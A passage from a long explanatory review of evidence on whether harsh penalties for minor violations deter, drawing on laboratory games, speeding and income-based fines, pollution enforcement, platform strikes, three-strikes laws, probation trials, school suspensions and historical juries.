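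The experiment also left out exit and graduated sanctions, both of which matter for a real community. Nobody could leave the group, so strong punishment could not drive honest members away, as it can when false positives make participation unprofitable. Members could not graduate their punishments because the computer showed the other two members' records anonymously and in a random order each time. If they had been able to track each member across rounds, they could have saved strong punishment for those who appeared to withhold twice in a row. Someone who had contributed both times would have had only a 1% chance of appearing to do so. Ambrus and Greiner did not test such a system.

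### Rules that users choose for themselves

The communities that Ostrom studied usually made their own rules, so their success may have depended on who chose the sanctions as well as on their severity. Cox and colleagues describe a case in Nepal, where the municipality of Dhulikhel banned people from taking anything from a forest in which villagers had customarily gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few people complied with the ban or helped to monitor it, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

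DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) separated the effect of voting from the effect of sanctions. In their experiment, 160 students in groups of four moved around a computer screen collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster near other tokens, so a group that collected too quickly destroyed its own supply. After three rounds without rules, half of the groups voted for a rule, such as waiting 60 seconds before collecting. The experimenters gave the other groups the same rules without a vote. In half of the groups in each condition, members could also sanction one another for three rounds, paying one token to remove two from another member. Nobody could sanction anyone in the last three rounds.

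In an experiment by DeCaro and colleagues, the same small sanction helped groups that had chosen their rule by vote and backfired in groups that had the rule imposed on them. Groups that had voted and could impose sanctions collected the most tokens. Groups with an imposed rule and sanctions collected the fewest, and did not improve significantly on their results without rules. After the sanctions ended, these groups still did worse, using up the tokens after about 125 seconds of a four-minute round, compared with about 210 seconds in the other three conditions.

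Voting alone did not make people accept the rule more. Just after the vote, acceptance on a seven-point scale averaged 4.85 among voters and 4.79 among people with an imposed rule. Three rounds later, it averaged 4.49 in groups that had both voted and had sanctions, and between 3.21 and 3.51 in all the others. Members of the groups with both also reported that the rule made them feel more secure. This supports Ostrom's idea that sanctions reassure people who already want to cooperate.

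Members used the sanctions only 30 times in groups that had voted and 36 times in groups that had not, so most of the effect must have come from the threat of sanctions or the feeling of being under threat. DeCaro and colleagues had only ten groups in each condition and never varied the size of the sanction. Their experiment shows that an imposed penalty can backfire even when it is tiny, but it does not show whether a vote would make a harsh penalty acceptable.

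Other experiments also give qualified support to letting the group choose its sanctions. Van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when participants choose them. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let participants vote on the design of formal sanctions, which were popular and efficient when they carried no up-front cost.

Groups can also vote on each use of a penalty. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. This increased both cooperation and average earnings compared with punishment by individuals, whether records were accurate or faulty. Its main advantage was preventing individuals from punishing people who had cooperated. In the earlier experiment, some members punished cooperators even in the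 first round, when they had no old offences to avenge. Requiring a second opinion before each punishment may therefore prevent some of the harm that a milder penalty would only reduce.

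## Fines and strikes in the field: speeding, pollution and online platforms

Speed cameras, pollution regulators and online platforms deal with far more people than a village guard does, and they usually follow a fixed schedule instead of matching the penalty to the person. The penalty can jump when a driver goes slightly faster or a company breaks the rules again. Researchers can use these jumps to measure, outside the laboratory, how people respond to heavier penalties for minor violations.

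### A speeding ticket and a larger speeding ticket

Dušek and Traxler studied Říčany, a town near Prague where cameras on five commuter roads recorded 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars. The cameras recorded every passing car, so the data show changes in driving as well as in the number of tickets. Cars at least 14 km/h over the limit got a ticket. The fine was about $39, or about $82 for cars at least 23 km/h over.

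Dušek and Traxler used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Comparing all ticketed drivers with all unticketed ones would be misleading, because the ticketed drivers drive faster anyway. Drivers measured at 14.1 km/h over the limit are probably much like those measured at 13.9, but only the first group gets tickets. If the two groups' later driving differs sharply, the tickets are the likely cause. Researchers estimate this difference by fitting a curve to the data on each side of the cutoff and measuring the gap between the curves at the cutoff.

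The design fails if drivers can control whether their recorded speed falls above or below the cutoff. That was unlikely in Říčany, because the police never published the 14 km/h threshold and the cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres. The data also showed no cluster of cars just below the cutoff.

A ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third. The share of trips fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. A separate analysis that followed cars before and after their first ticket found that drivers had not returned to their old habits even after two years. Drivers cut back on speeding of every degree rather than learning to drive at 13 km/h over the limit, apparently because they learned from the ticket that someone enforced the limit but not where enforcement began.

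Dušek and Traxler found that the first $39 of the fine reduced speeding by a third. The next $43, added at the second cutoff, more than doubled the fine but had no statistically significant further effect. The two steps differ in more than money, however, because drivers learn from the first step, but not the second, that the cameras lead to fines.

The second result is also much less certain, with about 16,000 cars in the comparison instead of 225,000. All the estimates pointed towards less speeding, and some were fairly large. On trips with little traffic ahead, the higher fine cut speeding by a further 8 percentage points, though only with weak statistical significance. The published version of the study describes the extra effect as "small but imprecisely estimated", which is more accurate than saying there was none.

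### Fines that rise with income

*How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) gives a clearer result from a much larger jump in the fine, using data from Finland. Drivers there who exceed the speed limit by up to 20 km/h pay a fixed fine of at most 200 euros. Above that, the fine depends on income and has no upper limit. In 2019 the police fined an ice hockey player 120,680 euros.

Just above the cutoff, drivers usually receive 10 to 12 "day-fines". For someone without dependants, each day-fine is one sixtieth of net monthly income above 255 euros. With ten day-fines, a driver who takes home 4,062 euros a month pays about 635 euros. The formula gives 142 euros for a driver who takes home 1,105, so that driver pays the legal minimum of 200.

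Kaila found no sign that drivers, even those with high incomes, stayed just below the cutoff to avoid the much larger fine. Many would have done so if they knew this schedule and could control their speed.

Receiving the larger fine did reduce reoffending. Drivers just above the cutoff paid about 200 euros more on average and were 15% less likely to commit another traffic offence in the next six months. Reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points among the quarter of drivers with the highest incomes, whose fines rose by about 500 euros, but hardly changed among the quarter with the lowest incomes, whose fines rose by only about 50 euros. The overall effect was no longer statistically significant after a year.

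Kaila suggests that drivers assume fines rise steadily with speed and revise that belief when they get an unexpectedly large fine. An earlier study found that drivers in Germany, where the fine schedule is stable and the same for everyone, do keep just below the speeds at which fines jump. Drivers may find such a simple schedule easier to learn.

Scaling fines to income also avoids some unnecessary severity. Kaila estimates that a uniform increase of 215 euros at the cutoff would prevent as much reoffending as the present system. But it would raise the total fine for drivers in the lowest income group from about 25% to 40% of a month's net income.

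### Raising fines for everyone

Both camera studies mainly measure how drivers respond after being caught. General increases in fines are a better test of deterrence among drivers who haven't been caught, but researchers have to rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

The best evidence that higher fines can backfire comes from very large increases. *Increasing traffic fines*, a summary by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, cites a 2016 meta-analysis that found no effect for increases of up to 50% and a 15% fall in violations for increases between 50% and 100%. Increases of more than 100% were associated with a 4% rise in violations, and SWOV calls them counterproductive.

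That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes* (2016), the meta-analysis, included only nine studies of compliance, and these differed in many respects. Its summary reports only that larger increases in penalties brought no reduction in violations. A 4% rise could easily reflect more traffic or fewer patrols. In 1992, for example, the Netherlands made penalties for drink-driving much harsher, and drink-driving then increased somewhat. But enforcement had also fallen sharply, and SWOV thinks this probably contributed to the increase.

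Higher fines seem to work better where people expect to be caught. Elvik and Christensen (2004) found that higher penalties in Norway improved compliance with speed limits only where there were cameras. In Switzerland, *Higher Fines—Fewer Traffic Offences?* measured the speed of 20,000 cars and checked 10,000 parked cars in five cities before and after fines at least doubled. Parking violations fell by 32%, but speeding did not change in the longer run. When the researchers left out cities with little enforcement, they found a 17% reduction.

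This pattern follows from the expected sanction. If a speeding driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ticket on each trip, doubling a 100-euro fine adds one cent to the expected cost of the trip. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same increase adds one euro.

People are less likely to pay heavier fines. Traxler and Dušek (2023), in *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues*, used 229,000 tickets from Říčany and found that a 10% higher fine reduced the share paid within 15 days by 1.2 percentage points, from about 70%. At these modest amounts, the town still collected about 60 cents of each extra dollar in fines.

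### Escalating penalties for polluters

Polluting factories have managers and lawyers who can study a schedule of penalties, so they might respond more to severity than drivers do. Under American air pollution law, penalties escalate much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. A plant with a violation faces more inspections and possible fines. If its violations are serious or keep recurring, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label it a high priority violator, and it then faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it has fixed every problem.

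Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. The refinery became a high priority violator, and a minor release the next year brought twice the usual fine. It made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of escalation using records of about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. They inferred how burdensome fines, inspections and the high-priority label were to plants from when the plants invested in pollution control. They then simulated how the same plants would behave under other penalty schedules. The table gives averages per plant per quarter.

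| Simulated policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Plants with high-priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual escalating schedule | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Actual schedule with top-level fines doubled | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

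Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or the EPA would have to impose about six times as much in fines to keep damage the same. The last row, which is closer to the question of extra severity, shows that doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by only 3.3%.

Escalation can achieve the same compliance with fewer fines because it mainly targets plants that have had time to fix the problem. Suppose a plant's filter breaks by chance and takes one quarter to replace, at a cost of 50. If the regulator charges 60 for every quarter in violation, the plant pays 60 before it can fix the problem, then replaces the filter to avoid the next fine. If the regulator waives the first fine and charges 60 from the second quarter on, the plant has just as much reason to replace the filter but pays no fine.

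Repair costs also vary between plants, and the regulator cannot see them. Under an escalating schedule, plants with cheap repairs can fix the problem while fines are still low, so the regulator needs heavy fines only for the others. This saves the regulator effort, since large fines lead to legal disputes and political pressure.

The simulation is probably biased towards leniency for first violations, because plants in the model invest only after they have broken a rule. If a factory can prevent the filter from breaking, waiving the first fine gives it less reason to do so. When Blundell and colleagues removed escalation, they also removed the other burdens of the high-priority label, so the 164% is not the effect of fines alone.

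### Whether to punish frequent violators harder

*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) seems to contradict the case for escalation. Shimshack and Ward studied 1,001 large industrial plants under American water pollution law between 2000 and 2006. Regulators fined frequent violators about six times as much per violation as infrequent ones, but Shimshack and Ward estimated that a small additional sanction would deter ten times as many violations if regulators aimed it at the infrequent violators rather than the frequent ones.

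In absolute numbers, a higher expected fine reduced violations more among frequent violators than among others. But threatening frequent violators is expensive, because the regulator has to carry out the threat so often.

Suppose one group of plants commits 2 violations a year and another commits 40. Raising the expected fine per violation by 1,000 adds about 2,000 in fines for the first group and 40,000 for the second. If this prevents 0.2 violations in the first group and 1 in the second, the second group responds more, but the regulator has to impose about 40,000 in extra fines there for each violation prevented, compared with 10,000 in the first group.

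The two studies are compatible if some escalation helps but current penalties already rise sharply with repeat violations. Blundell and colleagues compare escalating penalties with no escalation, while Shimshack and Ward ask where to add a little more punishment when frequent violators already pay much more. Both find little benefit from raising the highest penalties further.

They also make different assumptions about what plants can change. Shimshack and Ward's main analysis treats each plant as permanently a frequent or infrequent violator, so it leaves out a major benefit of escalation: plants may behave better to avoid harsher penalties. Their estimate is therefore more convincing for plants with long-standing problems than for plants that could become either frequent or infrequent violators.

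Warnings alone may be too mild for companies. In an earlier study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fines improved compliance but detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. The evidence that punishment deters corporate crime in general is weaker. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, Van Rooij and Fine describe a review of 116 studies that found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions. They suggest that punishment may have been too rare to deter anyone, and note that more enforcement can lead companies to hide violations better.

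### Strikes on the road and online

Many countries give drivers demerit points for traffic offences and suspend the licence of anyone who collects too many. Each offence carries a small immediate penalty and moves the driver closer to a severe one. SWOV's *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems* cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which crashes, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15% to 20%, but the effect had disappeared after a year and a half. According to SWOV, such systems work only briefly when the chance of detection is low or falling.

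Online platforms use a similar method on a larger scale. When Facebook removes a post for breaking its rules, it may give the account a strike, and restrictions grow as strikes accumulate. Meta, Facebook's owner, made this system milder in February 2023. Before then, users had often received 30-day posting bans for fairly minor violations. Under the new rules, they first received warnings and explanations, and restrictions typically began at the seventh strike. Serious violations, such as child exploitation, still brought immediate penalties.

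In support of the change, Meta reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Meta published no matching figure for similar users who received a harsher penalty, so this does not show that warnings work better than bans. Bans would be the better deterrent if 85% of these users would have followed the rules after one, and the worse deterrent if only 75% would have. The comparison would also have to account for users with a 30-day ban being unable to post for half of the 60 days.

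The figure also counts only violations that Meta detected. In January 2025 the company announced that it would stop searching automatically for less severe violations and wait for users to report them. Recorded reoffending could therefore fall after that date without any change in behaviour. Outside researchers cannot easily tell whether a fall reflects less reoffending or less detection without access to the company's data.

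Some evidence suggests that how a platform imposes a sanction affects whether users break the rules again. *Social Media Governance* (Tyler and colleagues, 2021) found that Facebook users who felt fairly treated when the company removed a post were less likely to break the rules later. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) found that Reddit users had fewer posts removed in the future if moderators had explained earlier removals. Neither study proves that perceived fairness or explanations caused the improvement. People who intend to follow the rules may be more likely to see a removal as fair, and moderators may choose to explain removals to users who seem likely to listen.

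## Field studies of harsh rules for small offences: courts, probation and schools

Demerit points and account strikes lead, at worst, to the loss of a licence or an account. California's three-strikes law of 1994 applied the same idea to prison sentences. Someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years for a third felony of any kind, in some cases petty theft.

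American probation offices, prosecutors and schools have also punished minor acts heavily, and some have since stopped. Researchers usually follow people who were punished or narrowly avoided punishment, so their results show how punishment harms the people who receive it much more clearly than whether it deters everyone else.

### The threat of a third strike

Under California's three-strikes law, a "strike" is a conviction for a serious or violent felony, and one strike doubles the sentence for any later felony (Bird, Gill and colleagues, 2022, *Three Strikes in California*). Someone with two strikes faced the same minimum sentence for stealing from a shop as for robbing it at gunpoint. The law is therefore the main real-world test of what happens when a penalty for minor offences removes marginal deterrence.

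Helland and Tabarrok's 2007 study, which Nagin reports, followed people who left prison in 1994 and had twice faced trial for a crime that counts as a strike. Of these people, 974 had received two strikes, and 473 had received only one because one of their trials ended in conviction for a lesser offence. Trial outcomes depend partly on luck, such as the quality of a witness or a defence lawyer.

The people with two strikes were arrested 15% to 20% less often, depending on the calculation. Helland and Tabarrok also found such a gap in Texas, which had a similar law, but not in New York or Illinois, which had no such law. This makes it more likely that the threat of a third strike caused the difference.

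The effect was small given how much longer the threatened sentence was. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that a third strike raised time served from about 5 years to 22. If quadrupling a sentence reduces arrests by 15%, making it 10% longer reduces them by about 1.2%.

Even this effect may not be due entirely to deterrence. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests on average than the comparison group (7.6 against 8.5), so they may have been less inclined to offend anyway. The drop was also mainly in drug arrests, which were 31% lower. Arrests for major violent and property crimes were only 0.3% lower, although the margin of error allows for a change of about 20% in either direction.

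The law was also expensive. In mid-2010 California held 8,647 people for third strikes, at about $47,000 per prisoner per year. If their sentences were four times as long as they would otherwise have been, the law accounted for about $300 million of the yearly cost. Based on estimates of how crime responds to police spending, the same money would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year if spent on police. The law was a better use of the money only if it prevented more crimes than that through deterrence and imprisonment combined.

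### Less crime but more violence

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, asked whether the law also changed which crimes people committed. She compared people with similar criminal histories before and after the law, using the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. The chance of reoffending within two years fell by 9 percentage points for people facing a second strike and by 14 points for people facing a third.

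Among people who reoffended while facing a third strike, the share who committed a violent crime rose by about 9 percentage points. They committed fewer burglaries and more robberies, which involve force, although both crimes counted as strikes. Some people also appear to have left the state to offend, most often in Nevada or Arizona, where repeat offenders faced milder laws.

Iyengar's estimates imply that the law reduced violent crime in California by a net 53,000 crimes a year. She estimated that it prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending at all, but added 21,000 violent crimes because some offenders switched to worse ones. About 50,000 crimes a year moved to other states, which reduces the benefit to the country as a whole.

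The violent share could also have risen without anyone switching to violence. For example, if a harsh law prevented 30 of a group's 70 non-violent crimes but only 2 of its 30 violent ones, the violent share would rise from 30% to 41% even though violent crime fell. Iyengar acknowledged this, but thought at least some people had switched, partly because more rape charges came with burglary or theft charges after the law. This could mean that burglars had become more willing to attack people they found at home.

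A more serious problem is that Iyengar appears to have misread the law. Her comparison depends on the order of a person's earlier crimes. She assumed that a home burglary activated the law and that every later felony then counted as a strike. If two people had each committed one theft and one home burglary, the one who committed the burglary first would have two strikes and the other only one. But according to Bird and colleagues, only serious or violent felonies count as strikes. The theft adds no strike in either order, so both people have one strike and face the same doubled sentence. Many of the people Iyengar treated as facing different penalties therefore faced the same one, which makes her estimates an unreliable guide to the effect of a third strike.

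### Whether three-strikes laws led to murders

By 1995, 24 states had passed three-strikes laws, most of them narrower than California's. A robber who faces life in prison has a motive to kill a witness, as Bentham warned. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for this effect in crime statistics from all 50 states for 1970 to 1998. They found the laws were associated with 10% to 12% more homicides in the short run, or about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and 23% to 29% more in the long run.

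The effect is not implausibly large. There are about six homicides for every 1,000 other violent crimes, so one extra killing per 1,000 would raise the number of homicides by about 17%. Other crimes did not rise in the same way, which suggests that a general crime wave did not cause the increase. *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy* (Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, 2002) found a similar pattern in 188 large cities, with short-run increases in homicides of 13% to 14%.

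However, the pattern across states does not fit the explanation well. California had the harshest law and used it far more than almost any other state, so fear of a third strike should have led to the most killings there. Marvell and Moody estimated that California's homicides rose 3% in one calculation and fell 3% in another, and neither change was statistically significant. Georgia, with the second harshest law, had the second smallest increase. Many of the states with larger increases had hardly sentenced anyone under their laws.

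Marvell and Moody suggest that in the harshest states the laws may have prevented about as many killings as they caused. If so, the most severe law did not increase homicides overall. Offenders elsewhere may also have feared laws that prosecutors seldom used, but the theory is then hard to test because it could explain a large effect under either a strong or a weak law.

Homicide fell across the country in these years, but it fell less in the states with three-strikes laws. The laws may not have caused this difference, because in the year before most of them took effect, homicides had already risen by 3.2% in the states that would adopt them and by 0.9% elsewhere. Marvell and Moody still found an increase after allowing for different trends, but their estimate fell to 7% or 8% when they left out New York, which had no such law and where homicides fell by 62% in five years.

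Killing a witness is also a poor way to avoid arrest, since American police solved about 66% of murders in 1997 and 26% of reported robberies. As Shavell's theory predicts, investigating murder more intensively can preserve marginal deterrence even where the two crimes carry equal sentences.

Crime totals for a state or city do not show whether the killers had two strikes, but Helland and Tabarrok's data on individuals do. In those data, people with two strikes were arrested for murder more than five times as often as people with one. But there were so few murders that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1), and there was no such increase in assaults. The three-strikes studies therefore give only weak support to the claim that a flat, severe penalty leads to worse offences. They do not refute it either, because the deaths of even a few witnesses would matter a great deal but be hard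 to detect.

### People released from third-strike sentences

In 2012 California voters passed Proposition 36, which limited life terms mainly to people whose third felony was itself serious or violent. People already in prison for lesser third strikes could ask a court for a shorter sentence, and more than 2,200 of them left prison early. Skog and Lacoe (2025), in *Three Strikes Resentencing under Proposition 36 (2012)*, found that 25% of them had a new conviction within three years, compared with 42% of everyone who left California's prisons in 2018–19. About 2% of the resentenced group committed a new serious or violent felony.

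This comparison does not show that early release reduces crime. Judges could refuse to release anyone who posed an unreasonable danger, and 88% of those released were over 45, compared with 23% of all people leaving prison. Within the resentenced group, the reconviction rate was about one percentage point lower for each extra year of age. But the results suggest that the state was paying to hold many people who had grown out of serious crime.

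Skog and Lacoe's figures also do not measure deterrence. That would require testing whether people with two strikes who were not in prison committed more minor felonies once those crimes no longer carried a life term.

### Probation and scarce jail space

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer argued in 2009 that punishment is often the scarce resource in enforcement, and that an authority can deter more by concentrating it. Jails have a limited number of beds, and courts can hold only so many hearings. Common violations therefore stay common because each violator is unlikely to be punished, while rare violations stay rare because the same jail can hold every violator.

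Suppose 100 people on probation must stop using drugs, and the local jail has room for 20 short stays a month. Each person will comply if the chance of jail after a violation is at least 50%. When all 100 violate, the chance is only 20%, so they keep violating. If only 30 violated, the chance would be 67%, and they would stop. Drug use in the same group can therefore settle at either a very high or a very low level, with no change in jail capacity.

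Kleiman and Kilmer showed that an authority can move from the bad outcome to the good one by concentrating its threats. In the example, the probation office could warn 20 people that any violation will certainly put them in jail. They comply, so the 20 places stay empty and the office can give the same warning to another 20, continuing until it has warned everyone and jailed very few.

More severe sanctions make this harder. If each stay were five times as long, the jail would have room for only four stays a month. The expected sanction would be unchanged if everyone violated, but the office could threaten only four people at a time with certain jail.

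The plan also fails if people cannot respond to the threat. If 15 of the first 20 are too addicted to stop, they fill 15 places, and the office has only five left to use as a threat against anyone else.

### The Hawaii trial and its replications

Judge Steven Alm of Hawaii faced much the same problem with probationers who used methamphetamine. Probation officers often recorded as many as ten missed or failed drug tests before reporting someone to the court, which might then send the person to prison. About a fifth of tests were positive, even though probationers knew the test dates weeks in advance.

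Alm started HOPE, a programme that punished every violation quickly and briefly. A judge first warned each person in open court. The person then had to call a hotline every morning and come in for a test that day if their assigned colour came up, which at first happened at least once a week. Anyone who failed went to jail at once, usually had a hearing within 72 hours, and received a short jail term.

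Angela Hawken and Kleiman tested HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 people at high risk of violating their probation. After a year, people assigned to HOPE had failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for people on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also faced about half as much time in jail or prison, an average of 138 days compared with 267. HOPE punished more violations but used less punishment overall, as Kleiman and Kilmer's model predicts.

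These results probably understate HOPE's effect on those who took part, since 30% of the people assigned to it never attended the warning hearing. After about six years, 42% of the people assigned to HOPE had been arrested again, against 47% of the comparison group. This gap was smaller than before and could be due to chance, but people assigned to HOPE were still only half as likely to have returned to prison. By then, 35% of the comparison group had also joined HOPE.

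Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tested similar programmes with about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The table compares the results after 12 months in Hawaii with those after about 21 months at the other four sites.

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary probation | Four sites, HOPE-style | Four sites, ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
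| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 26% | 22% |

The large gains did not reappear. Arrests were slightly lower under the HOPE-style programmes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). New convictions were similar, at 28% compared with 26% on ordinary probation. Fewer people in the HOPE-style programmes were arrested for property crimes (15% compared with 20%). A similar programme in Delaware, tested with 384 people, did not clearly reduce new arrests either.

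Poor execution does not seem to explain the difference. The four sites punished most violations, usually with a hearing within a week, although they struggled to meet the three-day target. Kleiman blamed a rigid design that ignored local conditions, while Alm blamed departures from his model and argued that HOPE had always combined sanctions with treatment and support from the judge. If he is right, Hawaii's results were only partly due to swift and certain punishment.

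None of these trials isolates the effect of severity. HOPE changed the size, speed and likelihood of punishment at the same time, as well as the amount of testing. Even if the replications had succeeded, they would not have shown that a short jail term deters better than an equally certain long one. Their disappointing results are not evidence for long terms either, since people on ordinary probation did about equally well.

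A credible threat can work when people are able to comply. David Weisburd and colleagues ran the New Jersey trial that Nagin cites, which dealt with overdue court payments. Of the people threatened with jail, 39% paid in full, compared with 13% of those on ordinary probation. Adding compulsory community service and help with finding work did not improve the result. The researchers had selected people who could afford to pay, whereas a drug user may not be able to stop using on demand.

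### Dropping charges for minor crimes

Even a mild formal penalty can do lasting harm if it comes with a criminal record. In *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023) studied people in the Massachusetts county that includes Boston who were accused of non-violent misdemeanours, such as petty theft, trespassing or driving without a valid licence. A prosecutor decides at the first court hearing whether to pursue such a case or drop it. Some prosecutors drop more cases than others, and defendants cannot choose their prosecutor.

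To see how this reveals the effect of prosecution, suppose a strict and a lenient prosecutor each handle 1,000 similar cases. The strict one drops 200 and the lenient one drops 300. If 29 fewer of the lenient prosecutor's defendants later face new charges, the difference should come from the 100 people whose treatment depended on which prosecutor was in court that day. For them, a dropped case reduced the risk of new charges by 29 percentage points.

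Agan and colleagues estimated that dropping a case for a minor offence reduced the person's risk of a new charge within two years from about 55% to 26%. The number of new charges fell by 60%. The effect was largest for people with no previous record, whose risk fell by 81%. For people with a record, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether dropping the case reduced or increased later offending.

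The formal punishment was usually light. Only 3.3% of the people the county prosecuted received a jail or prison sentence. According to *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), the Colorado Department of Public Safety's summary of an earlier draft, about three quarters of the prosecuted cases ended without a conviction. But prosecution gave every defendant a statewide record of the charge, which some employers could see. Agan and colleagues think this record caused most of the harm, because the effect appeared within three months and did not seem to depend on conviction or on how long the case took.

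That would also explain why a speeding ticket can reduce reoffending while a misdemeanour charge increases it. A ticket costs money but rarely leaves a criminal record. A study of felony cases in Texas by Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel is consistent with this explanation. First-time defendants who avoided a felony conviction through a diversion scheme were less likely to be convicted again and more likely to have a job.

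New charges are an imperfect measure of crime, because police may treat someone with a record more harshly for the same behaviour. Agan and colleagues found larger effects for offences where police have less choice about making an arrest, which suggests that behaviour changed too. The data also lacked the prosecutor's identity in 67% of otherwise suitable cases, though several checks suggested that these gaps were close to random.

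The estimate applies only to borderline cases, about a tenth of the total. It cannot show what would happen if prosecutors dropped cases that even the most lenient of them now pursue.

Defendants might offend less after a dropped charge while other people offend more because they no longer fear prosecution. The county partly tested this in 2019, when a new district attorney told her staff not to prosecute most non-violent misdemeanours. Reported crime did not appear to rise. This evidence about general deterrence is useful but much weaker than the evidence about defendants, since it comes from one county over a short period. Shops and residents may also stop reporting thefts and trespassing if they expect no prosecution.

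### Suspension and zero tolerance in schools

Zero-tolerance rules impose a fixed, severe punishment, such as suspension or expulsion, whatever the circumstances. In the United States they spread after a 1994 federal law required schools to impose a one-year expulsion on students who brought a gun. Many schools extended the approach to drugs, fights and minor disobedience. In 2008 a task force of the American Psychological Association found no good evidence that such rules had made schools safer.

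Simply comparing suspended students with others is misleading, because students who misbehave more are more likely to be suspended and also more likely to get into trouble later. Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming avoided this problem by comparing whole schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. The district redrew its school boundaries in 2002, which sent similar students from the same areas to different schools, some of which suspended students much more often than others.

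Students assigned to a stricter school were 15% to 20% more likely to be arrested and imprisoned as adults. A stricter school here means one with a suspension rate one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between schools. If 200 out of 1,000 students would otherwise be arrested, this increase would mean 30 to 40 more students arrested. Students at stricter schools also completed less education. The harm was greatest for boys and minority students.

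Unlike the Boston study, this one includes students who were never punished, so its results reflect any benefits to them from deterred misbehaviour or calmer classrooms. The results are therefore evidence that strict discipline did net harm to students as a group, at least on these outcomes. They do not show how much of the harm fell on suspended students.

Stricter schools may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their teachers. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues addressed this by studying what happened when principals moved between schools, and again found that strictness was harmful. But a high suspension rate can mean that a school punishes each offence more severely, or that it notices and punishes more offences. The study therefore cannot show whether a school should replace long suspensions with short ones or with none.

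Reforms that reduced suspensions have had mixed results. In 2012 New York City stopped suspending middle-school students for non-violent, disorderly behaviour. Ashley Craig and David Martin found that mathematics scores then rose by 0.05 standard deviations in the most affected schools relative to other schools. Students who were unlikely to be suspended also benefited, and relations with teachers improved. In Los Angeles, however, Nolan Pope and George Zuo found that looser suspension policies lowered average achievement and led more teachers to leave. Students at high risk of suspension gained a little, but their many classmates lost more in total.

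## How severity changes the behaviour of juries, prosecutors and people who report

Most penalties depend on people who may decline to act if they think the penalty is excessive. A victim has to complain, a prosecutor has to bring a charge and a jury has to convict. Similarly, a teacher who thinks suspension is too harsh for a scuffle can break it up and tell nobody. Bentham warned that such refusals make punishment less certain, and Andreoni's model predicts the same for juries.

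Small drops in reporting, charging and conviction rates compound. Suppose victims report 50% of thefts, prosecutors charge 80% of reported cases and juries convict in 75% of those charged. A thief then has a 30% chance of conviction. If a harsher penalty makes each group a tenth less likely to act, the chance falls to about 22%. If that penalty is 20% heavier, the expected sanction falls by about 13%, so it would deter less than the old one. A penalty twice as heavy would still raise the expected sanction by 46%.

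### Juries that undervalued stolen goods

By the early 1800s, English law punished more than 200 offences with death, including pickpocketing, as the economist Randi Hjalmarsson explains in *Episode 31* (2020) of the podcast Probable Causation. Lawmakers had earlier made it a capital offence to steal sheep or to shoplift goods worth more than 5 shillings, according to the history website Brewminate.

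Jurors who thought death too harsh could convict the defendant of a lesser offence instead of acquitting, which they did in about a fifth of eighteenth-century trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Theft from a house, for example, carried death if the goods were worth 40 shillings or more. According to *The Trial*, a chapter of the book *Tales from the Hanging Court*, juries often committed "pious perjury" by valuing goods at 39 shillings when they were plainly worth more, even when the thief had stolen coins.

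The Spectator's *Old Bailey Sessions* reported such a case in January 1829. Mary Rice, a widow, was on trial for stealing a watch and other items worth £9, a capital offence if the goods were worth at least £5. The judge said that people often accused juries of understating values out of humanity, but told the jurors that they could not do so here. He shook his head when they valued the goods at £4 19s, a shilling below the threshold.

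Others could also prevent an execution. The clerk could frame the charge as a non-capital offence, the case failed if the prosecutor, often the victim, did not appear, and the king could pardon anyone the jury convicted. But individual cases cannot show how much the death penalty reduced convictions, because jurors also considered a defendant's age, sex and character. They might have been lenient towards Mary Rice whatever the sentence.

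### Verdicts after the death penalty ended

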